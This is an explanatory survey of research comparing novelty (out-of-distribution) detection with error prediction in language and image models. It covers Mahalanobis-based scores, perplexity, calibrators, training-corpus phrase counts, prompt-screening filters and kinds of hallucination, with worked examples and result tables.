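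Plain Mahalanobis distance (MD) does not reliably detect inputs that differ only slightly from the reference data. To find out why, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) split the distance by direction in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. In a test with two similar sets of photographs, novel images could be distinguished from familiar ones in the 120 directions where the training data varied most. In the remaining directions, both kinds of image were about equally far from the centre. MD adds up all the directions, so the uninformative ones obscured the difference.

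Their fix, *relative Mahalanobis distance* (RMD), subtracts the distance to a second, broader cloud:

RMD(*z*) = MD(*z*) − MD₀(*z*)

MD₀ is the Mahalanobis distance from an input to a Gaussian fitted to background data. Subtracting MD₀ from the input's distance to the training data cancels the contribution of any direction that varies in the same way in both datasets.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose the BBC articles form a cloud centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. General web text forms a cloud centred on (4, 0), with a variance of 4 in both directions. Only the first direction separates BBC articles from general web text, because the two clouds have the same centre and variance in the second.

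| Input | Position | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BBC article | (0, 2) | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Unusual BBC article | (0, 6) | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Article from elsewhere | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the unusual BBC article, MD is 0²/1 + 6²/4 = 9, and MD₀ is (0 − 4)²/4 + 6²/4 = 13. The ordinary BBC article and the outside article are both two units from the BBC centre, so straight-line distance can't separate them. MD separates them, with scores of 1 and 4 respectively, but ranks the unusual BBC article as the most novel of the three. RMD is −4 for both BBC articles and 3 for the outside article.

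RMD also equals, up to an additive constant, twice the logarithm of the ratio of the vector's probability density under the background Gaussian to its density under the reference Gaussian. A positive score therefore suggests that the input looks more like general text than like the training data, though because of the constant, the two densities aren't exactly equal at a score of zero.

In a simulation where only one direction was informative, Ren, Fort and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 with Mahalanobis distance (MD) and 1.00 with relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). When they used a pretrained language model to detect requests outside the categories an assistant was built to handle, the AUROC was 0.75 with MD and 0.92 with RMD. After they fine-tuned the model on the supported categories, both methods scored about 0.98. They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions,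 which leaves little for RMD to correct.

The Gaussian is an approximation of the cloud of vectors. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the performance of MD varied widely between image models because the vectors varied so much in length that the cloud was far from Gaussian. Rescaling every vector to the same length before fitting the Gaussian consistently improved detection across 44 models.

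### A classifier for familiar and background text

A developer who has background data can also train a classifier to distinguish it from the reference data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fitted a logistic regression to the same averaged vectors and used its logit for "background" as the novelty score. They show that RMD reduces to a classifier of this form if the reference and background vectors have the same covariance. RMD allows the covariances to differ, so its boundary can be curved, while the boundary from logistic regression is flat.

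Neither method needs examples of the novel inputs it is meant to detect, but both depend on background data broad enough to substitute for those examples.

### A BBC summariser reads other sources

Ren, Luo and colleagues tested all these detectors on PEGASUS, a model designed for summarisation. They fine-tuned it on XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They used C4, a large crawl of English web pages, as the background data, and fitted each cloud to 10,000 examples. They then gave the model news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 other news publications (Newsroom), and three kinds of informal text. A detector's AUROC measured how well it separated each source from held-out BBC articles.

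They computed every distance twice, once from the article and once from the model's summary. The reference cloud for summaries came from the human-written summaries in XSUM, and the background cloud came from the model's own summaries of web pages.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
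| Article, RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Article, classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Summary, perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Summary, MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Summary, RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Summary, classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Almost every method detects Reddit stories and chats, which are very different from BBC news. The methods differ most on CNN/DailyMail, where RMD improves on MD, especially when computed from the article, and the classifier does better still. However, the classifier gave other news sources and informal text largely overlapping scores, a weakness that the AUROCs don't show. RMD placed the news sources between BBC articles and informal text, so it would work better for an operator who wants to accept slightly unfamiliar articles and reject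 very unfamiliar ones.

On CNN/DailyMail, distances computed from the summary did much better than distances computed from the article. Ren, Luo and colleagues suggest this is because bad summaries look very different from the human-written ones. For some articles, for example, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted."

### Why perplexity fell below chance

With an AUROC of 0.424, perplexity made the BBC article look more novel than the CNN/DailyMail article in about 58% of pairs.

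This was the perplexity of the summary given the article, so it measured how predictable the summary's wording was to the model. That depends heavily on whether the model is copying. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured summarisers' uncertainty at each step as entropy. On CNN/DailyMail, the median entropy was 0.95 when a model wrote a two-word phrase that also appeared in the article, and 2.27 when it wrote a new one. Summaries in that dataset consist largely of phrases copied from the article, while XSUM summaries mostly rephrase it.

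Suppose the BBC-trained model rephrases a BBC article and gives each token a probability of 0.5, then copies a sentence from a CNN article and gives each token 0.9. The CNN output has the lower perplexity, about 1.11 compared with 2, so the CNN article looks more familiar. This explanation of the result is plausible but unproven, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset and didn't test an XSUM model on CNN articles.

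Reversing the score wouldn't fix the problem, because it would raise the AUROC on CNN/DailyMail to 0.576 but lower it on Reddit stories from 0.909 to 0.091. The more elaborate scores based on output probabilities that Ren, Luo and colleagues tried had the same problem. On CNN/DailyMail, averaging MaxProb over the summary's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.343, and averaging perplexity over ten runs, each with different parts of the network switched off, gave 0.497.

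The same thing happened with an English–French translation model. On text about information technology, the translation's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 and its RMD had an AUROC of 0.951. On film subtitles, the AUROCs were 0.359 and 0.959.

### A novel source that the model handled well

The translation tests also included a set of legal texts that none of the detectors could pick out. RMD scored 0.389 on the English input and 0.355 on the French output, and the best score from any detector was 0.511. By the benchmark's standard this is a complete failure, because the legal texts came from a different collection than the training data.

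There are good reasons to accept the detectors' results over the labels for the legal texts. Ren, Luo and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in these texts also appeared in the training sample, a larger share than for any other test set, including held-out text from the training collection. The model also translated the legal texts better than any other test set, with an average score of 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out text. Flagging the legal texts as novel would have matched the labels but would not have helped someone who wanted good translations.

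The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) of the summary separated CNN/DailyMail articles from BBC news with an AUROC of 0.958, but human raters saw a fairly small difference in quality. On a scale where 1 is best, they gave the summaries an average of 0.70 for BBC articles and 0.62 for CNN/DailyMail. Summaries of chats were much worse, averaging 0.38. A detector that flagged CNN/DailyMail and chats equally often would get equal credit for both, so Ren, Luo and colleagues scored the choice of which outputs to show as a separate task.

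### Detecting typos

In the typo experiment, the label records whether the story contains misspelled words, and the experimenters also know how many. Suresh and colleagues compared three scores at two levels of misspelling.

| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |

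Entropy was again the weakest. The energy score is their own, and it uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild each of the model's activations from a small number of features. For an activation *x*, which the autoencoder rebuilds as *x̂*, the score is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / *s* + Σ *zᵢ* log((1 − *pᵢ*) / *pᵢ*)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by its typical value on the training data, *s*. In the second term, *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *pᵢ* is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active half the time adds nothing, while one active 1% of the time has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the activation poorly or uses rare features to reconstruct it.

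Two detectors can both detect unfamiliar inputs and still disagree about individual ones. The energy score and Mahalanobis distance each separated clean stories from misspelled ones reasonably well at the 20% dose of misspelling, but the correlation between them was −0.07. At the 80% dose, the correlation was 0.66.

Suresh and colleagues repeated the energy test with Llama 3.1 8B, which was pretrained on a far larger and more varied corpus. The scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more than they had for the small model, probably because Llama had seen many typos in training. The same misspelled story is therefore less novel to Llama than to the small model.

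They also tested how typos affect accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with 5% of the words misspelled, and to 68.8% with 75% misspelled. Misspelling the first 5% of words lowered accuracy more than misspelling another 70% did, so even a perfect measure of how many typos a question contains would be a poor guide to how much they lower accuracy.

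### Counting phrases in the pretraining corpus

When a developer has published the pretraining corpus, a system can look the input up in it. The usual tool is a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a computer can find and count them by repeatedly halving the search range. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, a search takes about 40 halvings. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) built a suffix array for RedPajama to test whether these counts help predict hallucinations.

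Nik Khah used infini-gram, a public index of this kind, and notes that each count is a minimum, because the search misses copies with a different quotation mark or line break. Counts are especially unreliable for long passages. A 140-word paragraph usually returns zero, even when it comes from a famous novel that appears many times in the corpus. Counting whole prompts would therefore make nearly every long prompt look unfamiliar.

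A system can estimate how familiar an input is by counting how often short pieces of it appear in the training corpus. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) estimates each word's probability from the longest run of words immediately before it that the corpus contains. If "sat on the" occurs 1,000 times and "sat on the mat" occurs 50 times, "mat" gets a probability of 0.05. These probabilities give a perplexity without using a neural network. The paper restricts its main analysis to models whose pretraining data is public, because the estimate is accurate only for them.

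Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) indexes the whole pretraining corpus of two small open models in 512-token chunks. For each text it scores, it retrieves the 100 most promising chunks and compares their meaning with the text's. The paper scores text that the models generate, but the same search could score prompts.

In a test by Nik Khah, a model's own perplexity was a poor substitute for searching the corpus. The test compared sentences from the middle of six novels with near-copies that the corpus did not contain, most of which differed by one word. The perplexity of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.60, and did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies in the corpus than on those with fewer than ten. The AUROC was 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median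 of about 1,200 copies, but this figure is rough because there were only 12 such lines. Memorization may explain little of even the 0.60, because novelists tend to choose better words than the substitutes.

Despite these results, perplexity can still be useful for detecting novelty. A model can predict an ordinary sentence well without having seen it, and a new sentence in a familiar style arguably belongs to the reference distribution. Phrase counts test whether the corpus contains the exact words, while perplexity tests whether it contains similar text.

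### Screening prompts

An operator may want to detect unfamiliar input even when the model could answer it well. For example, a company may want its customer-service model to turn away requests unrelated to its business. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* approaches this with a small auxiliary model that tracks how activations change from layer to layer.

Detecting unfamiliar input can also help block harmful prompts. Predicting correctness doesn't help with this, because an accurate answer to a request for a dangerous recipe is worse than a wrong one. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts, so they can miss new kinds of attack. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use only safe prompts, about 40,000 from public collections of instructions, and flag anything too far from them.

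In a demonstration with 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance. The full system uses three embedding models to turn each prompt into vectors, then measures how each vector's nearest neighbours overlap with those of the safe prompts. Finally, it checks whether these measurements are typical of safe prompts.

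On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the better version of the system had an AUROC of 0.994. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best specialised safety models flagged more than half. It did much worse on the subtler material in XSTest, where its AUROC was 0.580 and it flagged 88% of safe prompts at the equivalent threshold. Plain RMD, a baseline in the paper, had an AUROC below 0.5 on all six sets of adversarial prompts.

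The strong results should be read with some caution because the harmful and safe examples came from different sources. OffensEval consists of tweets, while the safe prompts are instructions written for an assistant. A detector could do well by telling tweets from instructions, and it might then flag a harmless tweet too. OR-Bench is a fairer test because its harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The system's AUROC there was 0.934, so it seems to detect more than the source. But even the version with fewer false alarms flagged 22% of the harmless prompts when it caught 95% of the harmful ones.

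## What happens when one signal is used for the other task

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 queries. Of these, 900 resemble its reference data, and it gets 10% of them wrong. The other 100 are novel, and it gets 50% of them wrong.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar query** | 810 | 90 |
| **Novel query** | 50 | 50 |

A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the 100 novel queries. Withholding those answers stops 50 of the 140 errors but also discards 50 right answers. Coverage falls to 90%, and risk falls from 14% to 10%. A perfect correctness predictor that withheld the same number of answers would stop 100 errors and reduce risk to 4.4%.

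AUROC also falls when a signal is used for the other task. A perfect detector that gives only two scores leaves many pairs of queries tied, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of positives and negatives it flags. The novelty detector flags 36% of the wrong answers (50 of 140) and 6% of the right ones (50 of 860), so its AUROC for finding errors is about 0.65. A perfect two-score correctness predictor has an AUROC of 0.70 for finding novelty, because it flags 50% of the novel queries and 10% of the familiar ones.

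How much AUROC drops when the signals are swapped depends on how much more often the model errs on novel input than on familiar input. If the assistant got all 100 novel queries wrong, the two AUROCs would rise to 0.76 and 0.95. If it got only 10% of them wrong, the same error rate as on familiar queries, both would be 0.50.

### A reading model tested on other sources

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested how much worse a question-answering system does when one signal is used for the other task. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, where the model answers a question by marking a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage. Each test used 8,000 questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, whose passages come from news articles, web snippets or other parts of Wikipedia. They measured how many questions the system could answer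 while keeping a chosen share of its answers right.

Besides MaxProb, they tried a *calibrator*, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the model hadn't trained on and 1,600 questions from a second collection, which was never the one used in the test.

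The outlier detector used for comparison has the same kind of classifier, the same seven numbers as input and the same training questions. It differs only in its labels, which are "SQuAD or not" instead of "right or wrong". The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of training and test collections.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area under risk–coverage curve |
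|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% | 24.2 |
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.3 |
| Calibrator trained on both | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

Training on the novelty label instead of the correctness label reduced coverage at 80% accuracy by 18 points. The outlier detector also did worse than MaxProb, which needs no extra training.

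The main reason is that the model could answer many of the outside questions. It was right on 81% of SQuAD questions, and its accuracy on the other collections ranged from 18% on SearchQA, a set of *Jeopardy!* questions, to 48% on TriviaQA. Rejecting everything unfamiliar also rejects the outside questions the model answers correctly. The outlier detector also isn't trained to rank the right SQuAD answers above the 19% that are wrong.

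A better novelty detector would have helped, but even a perfect one could not have raised accuracy to 90%, because it would treat all SQuAD questions alike. The system would answer every SQuAD question and no others, giving 50% coverage and 81% accuracy. The calibrator reached 90% accuracy while answering 29% of the questions.

Information about novelty can still help a correctness predictor. Passage length differs a lot between the collections, so it partly indicates where a question came from, although longer passages also contain more possible answers. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7% when Kamath and colleagues removed passage length from the calibrator, and to 24.6% when they removed the model's probabilities instead.

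The calibrator beat MaxProb for every pair of datasets, but the size of the gain varied. Training on TriviaQA helped with SearchQA, since both use web snippets, while no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Some of the calibrator's apparent mistakes were grading errors. In a sample of confident TriviaQA answers that were marked wrong, 62% were acceptable alternatives or slightly different spans of the right text.

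### Why MaxProb answered too many outside questions

MaxProb was lower on average for questions from outside SQuAD than for SQuAD questions, but not low enough to match the drop in accuracy. When MaxProb was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere, but a single threshold gives the same decision in both cases.

When MaxProb's threshold was set so that 80% of accepted answers were right overall, 92% of those on SQuAD were right, compared with 58% of those on outside questions. Someone who asked only outside questions would therefore get a much less reliable system than the overall figure suggests.

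Kamath and colleagues found that MaxProb did about as well as the calibrator when all the questions came from SQuAD or all came from outside it, so the difference between them matters only when the sources are mixed. Within one source, overconfidence raises the scores of right and wrong answers together and need not change their order. In a mixture, it ranks doubtful answers to outside questions above better answers to SQuAD questions. The calibrator partly corrected this. Of the questions it let the system answer, 68% came from SQuAD, compared with 62% for MaxProb. Accuracy on the outside questions it accepted was 60%, only slightly higher than with MaxProb.

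### Questions that have no answer

Neither the calibrator nor MaxProb was much use for finding unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions whose answers aren't in the passage but that look very similar to answerable ones. Kamath and colleagues picked the best threshold for calling a question unanswerable and scored the resulting system on exact matches. The calibrator scored 54.0% and MaxProb 53.1%, while a baseline that labeled every question the same way scored 48.9%.

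Training the reading model on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to the original set, didn't help with ordinary errors either. The calibrator's area under the risk–coverage curve fell only from 18.47 to 18.38. An outlier detector would presumably miss the unanswerable questions too, because their topics and wording match the training data.

Somov and Tutubalina (2025) found that a confidence score was more likely to catch an unanswerable question than a wrong database query for an answerable one. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, they tested language models that translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The test questions were about hospital records, and the database couldn't answer some of them. For most of the models, the score was the entropy of the most uncertain token in the query. The models had trained only on answerable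 questions, so the unanswerable ones may have looked more out of place than those in SQuAD 2.0.

The same scores rejected many correct queries when the test questions involved new databases, longer queries, or new query structures. Users then received only one or two correct queries for every five requests. Averaged over all the tests and models, the best rejection rule caught 80% of the errors, but 36% of the queries it rejected were correct.

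### Counting a question's phrases in the training corpus

Kamath and colleagues' outlier detector compared questions with a small fine-tuning set, so a system that could look questions up in the whole pretraining corpus might do better. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* tests this using an index of RedPajama's 1.3 trillion tokens. It counts how often each question's phrases, from one to five tokens long, occur in the corpus. It then checks whether the average count predicts hallucinations by two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, that were trained on that corpus.

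The counts were a weak signal of correctness. For the larger model, they reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 on two sets of factual questions that it had to answer from memory. On CoQA, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, they had no measurable relation to correctness. On all three datasets, the average log-probability of the model's answer was a better predictor.

Exact counts are a crude measure of whether a model has learned what it needs. In one of the sets, NQ-Open, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences didn't occur anywhere in the corpus. Even an ordinary phrase, "asked king to send him", was missing. A question can also use very common phrases to ask for a rare fact.

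On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the best accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 64.2% to 73.3% on NQ-Open when counts were added to the log-probability. The NQ-Open results varied a lot between runs. The classifiers with counts also received the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for the whole gain. Part of the NQ-Open gain came from cases where the model wrote "Q:" instead of an answer. Counting the phrases in the *answer* helped detect those cases, but a simple formatting check would have caught them too.

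These are small, fairly old models, and exact matching misses paraphrases. A better measure of coverage might predict errors more accurately, but it would still be of little help on questions that the model gets wrong despite plentiful training data.

### Confidence as a novelty detector

Using confidence to find novel inputs has a similar problem. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that being unsure which label to choose is different from having received a novel input. They also object to scores based on hidden states, such as Mahalanobis distance, because a novel input can have much the same features as the training data.

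Scores based on output probabilities can mistake familiar images for novel ones and novel images for familiar ones. The scores had an AUROC of only around 0.6 when used to separate novel images from familiar photographs that contained several objects, taken from the large labelled collection ImageNet. Classifiers were also as confident about novel pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, so the scores separated the two no better than chance.

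Li, Lu and colleagues found the same problem across 14 image models. When they set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, the scores based on output probabilities also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel ones.

Hidden states can also fail to reveal unfamiliar input, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its training classes. In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with about 95% accuracy. The experimenters then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. As a result, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

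To see how much a better distance measure could help, they trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of both familiar and novel images, with the correct labels. A real detector wouldn't have the novel examples, so the classifier's performance is a rough upper limit. Even with the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest comparison was more than 5 points below perfect. Using only the most informative directions improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

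Measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters instead of its labels is a common remedy, but it doesn't remove the mismatch. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the model trains on more familiar data. Novel inputs would still exist, so the uncertainty can't measure novelty.

The other remedy is to train the model to give low confidence on a collection of novel images. This improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on images with familiar labels and an altered appearance.

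Nearly all this evidence comes from image classifiers with fixed labels. The one language experiment used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted at least 92% of the pairs from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so BART may well have been right about many of its pairs. High confidence on those pairs could therefore be useful for predicting whether BART's answers are right, even though it would be a failure to detect unfamiliar input.

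The argument works best as a warning against assuming that confidence measures novelty. Confidence can still sometimes help detect novel input. For example, MaxProb beat perplexity in the tests with new news topics described earlier, where the novel stories fitted none of the classifier's labels.

### When the same scores get opposite rankings

How a benchmark treats familiar inputs that the model gets wrong can determine which method scores best. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, compared MaxProb with GradNorm, a score computed from the gradients used to train a network. The familiar images came from ImageNet and the novel ones from four other collections. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images, then measured the share of novel images it also accepted.

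MaxProb let through 27.5 percentage points more of the novel images than GradNorm when all the ImageNet test images counted as familiar, but 16.6 points fewer when only the correctly classified ones did. The classifier, images and scores were the same in both comparisons.

The reversal happens because MaxProb tends to give wrong answers low confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 familiar images right. To accept 95% of the 100, the threshold has to be low enough to let in at least 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and a threshold that low also lets in many novel images. If only the 80 right ones count, accepting 95% means accepting just 76 of them, so the threshold can be much higher.

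The first comparison therefore penalises MaxProb for giving low confidence to wrong answers. The second avoids this, but doesn't test whether the score can separate novel images from *all* familiar ones. For the same reason, it matters that Hendrycks and Gimpel's original paper gives two descriptions of the familiar examples in its novelty test.

Zhu and colleagues propose redefining "in-distribution" to mean the inputs a model gets right. Under that definition, a detector should reject a misclassified familiar image and accept a sketch that the model labels correctly. They tested nine scores this way on 45 classifiers and found that none consistently beat MaxProb by a significant margin. On Swin-B, a recent network, MaxProb's error rate was 0.14 points higher than the best score's and 34 points lower than GradNorm's.

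In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) make a similar change for language models. They use a statistical test from novelty detection, but their reference set consists of prompts that the model answers correctly. For each new prompt, the system computes scores such as semantic entropy and compares them with those of the reference prompts. If 4 of 99 reference prompts have a semantic entropy at least as high as the new prompt's, the new prompt gets a *p*-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 0.05. The test combines the *p*-values from several scores and flags the prompt if they are low enough.

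The test comes from novelty detection, but here it predicts whether the model's answer is correct. It can flag an ordinary question that the model gets wrong, and it should not flag an unusual one that the model answers consistently. It uses word overlap to decide which prompts belong in the reference set, so it has the grading problems described earlier.

### The case for testing every score on errors

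If a score is meant to stop wrong answers, the simplest reform is to test how well it detects them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for this because correctness is better defined than novelty. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9%. Anyone with the labels can identify the images the classifier got wrong, even though nobody can say at which step the images became out-of-distribution.

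They also simulated a perfect novelty detector on 27 collections of novel images, with two networks. Even when every novel image belonged to a class the networks had never seen, the detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests. It missed more when the novelty came from blur, brightness or pixelation, or from deliberate attacks on the networks. In those cases, it also rejected many images that the networks classified correctly.

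The 7% figure probably understates the problem in everyday use. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar images wrong and every image from a new class wrong. If half the inputs are from new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 95% of the errors. If only a tenth of the inputs are from new classes, it catches 69%, because familiar inputs now account for a larger share of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across the 54 combinations of network and novel dataset. In their statistical comparisons, the detectors ranked differently for detecting novelty than for detecting errors. One practical lesson was to leave the network's own mistakes out of the reference data when fitting a detector, which raised the share of errors one detector caught from 75% to 77% with almost no increase in false alarms.

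In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) propose the area under the risk–coverage curve as the main test for every score meant to catch a classifier's failures. They prefer it to AUROC because some methods change the classifier as well as the score, and a method that causes the classifier to make more errors can get a higher AUROC if those errors are easy to spot. The area under the risk–coverage curve also depends on how many errors the classifier makes.

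They compared scores from several research fields on familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The table shows some of the results for one kind of network, a vision transformer. Each figure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Test | MaxProb | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, familiar | 86.1 | 188 |
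| Wildlife photographs, with new species | 267 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, with images from another collection | 208 | 185 |
| House-number digits, with digits held out of training | 147 | 124 |

MaxProb or a close variant was the best or nearly the best method on every test except those with new classes. Mahalanobis distance did better on most of the new-class tests, though not on the wildlife photographs. Someone who tested only new classes could easily conclude that Mahalanobis distance was the better safeguard in general.

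MaxProb can also do worse than other scores simply because very high probabilities can round to exactly 1, which erases the order between them. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AUROC for finding errors was 0.859 with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that this rounding may have affected earlier comparisons with the same kind of network.

The pattern also holds for medical images. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six image collections, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. None consistently beat the simple probability baseline at finding errors on familiar images, although several had done well elsewhere at detecting unfamiliar input or improving calibration.

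### Novel problems with right answers

A language model can correctly answer a problem that nobody has solved before, unlike a classifier, which can't correctly label an image from a new class. In 2026, Khaitan and colleagues tested a frontier model that resolved about nine of the 87 mathematical conjectures it attempted.

If "novel" means that the training data contained no solution, all open problems are novel. A perfect detector of such novelty would give them all the same score, so it would have an AUROC of 0.5 at separating the problems the model can solve from those it can't. The model's own estimates of its chances were far too high, but their AUROC was above 0.5.

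The text of an open problem can also be very familiar to a model. If mathematicians have written about a famous conjecture for decades, perplexity or phrase counts would probably mark a question about it as familiar, even though the training data contains no proof.

### Reasons to detect novelty anyway

The case for a shared test applies to scores that people use to catch errors, but novelty detectors have other uses. Jaeger and colleagues accept that novelty labels suit problems such as anomaly detection, where there may be no task for a model to get wrong. An engineer monitoring a machine's sensors may want to know about an unusual reading even if no model has used it to make a prediction. A company that uses a filter to keep its assistant on one subject should grade the filter on whether it recognises that subject.

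Unfamiliar input can also serve as a warning when nobody has graded the answers. A hospital that starts using a new scanner can detect immediately that its images have changed, but it may wait months to learn which of the model's diagnoses were wrong. The change is a good reason to have a specialist label a sample of the new images, though it doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

Novelty also affects how far an operator can trust a correctness predictor. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, answers with a MaxProb of 0.6 were right 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. An operator who had checked the score only on SQuAD would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on outside questions. A novelty detector could have shown that the 80% figure no longer applied, though not which answers were wrong.

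## Familiar inputs answered wrongly

When a model has to guess at a fact missing from its training data, a novelty detector may flag the question as unusual, and the model will often spread its probability over several answers. When a model gets a familiar question wrong, the novelty score and the confidence score can both look normal. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but built his career in Chicago, so web text often mentions him together with Chicago. A model that gives Chicago as his birthplace makes a confident mistake about someone who appears throughout its training data.

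### Errors driven by a strong association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* to illustrate an *associated hallucination*, a wrong answer that relies on something the model has learned about the subject of the question. An *unassociated hallucination* hardly depends on the subject, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of someone it has learned nothing about.

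To tell the two apart, Cheang and colleagues used earlier findings about how models recall facts. The early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states of his name. *Attention*, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, then carries some of it to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into the next word. The researchers ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with attention to the subject's name blocked. They compared the model's output probabilities in the two runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ.

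Suppose the probability of "Chicago" falls from 0.8 to 0.05 when the model can't use Obama's name. The answer depends on the name, so the error is associated. If "Portland" has a probability of about 0.05 with or without the obscure person's name, the error is unassociated. The cutoff between the two kinds of error was the average divergence for right answers.

The test prompts asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers, and the table gives the AUROCs. For each of the first three signals, they trained a separate probe for each kind of error.

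| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

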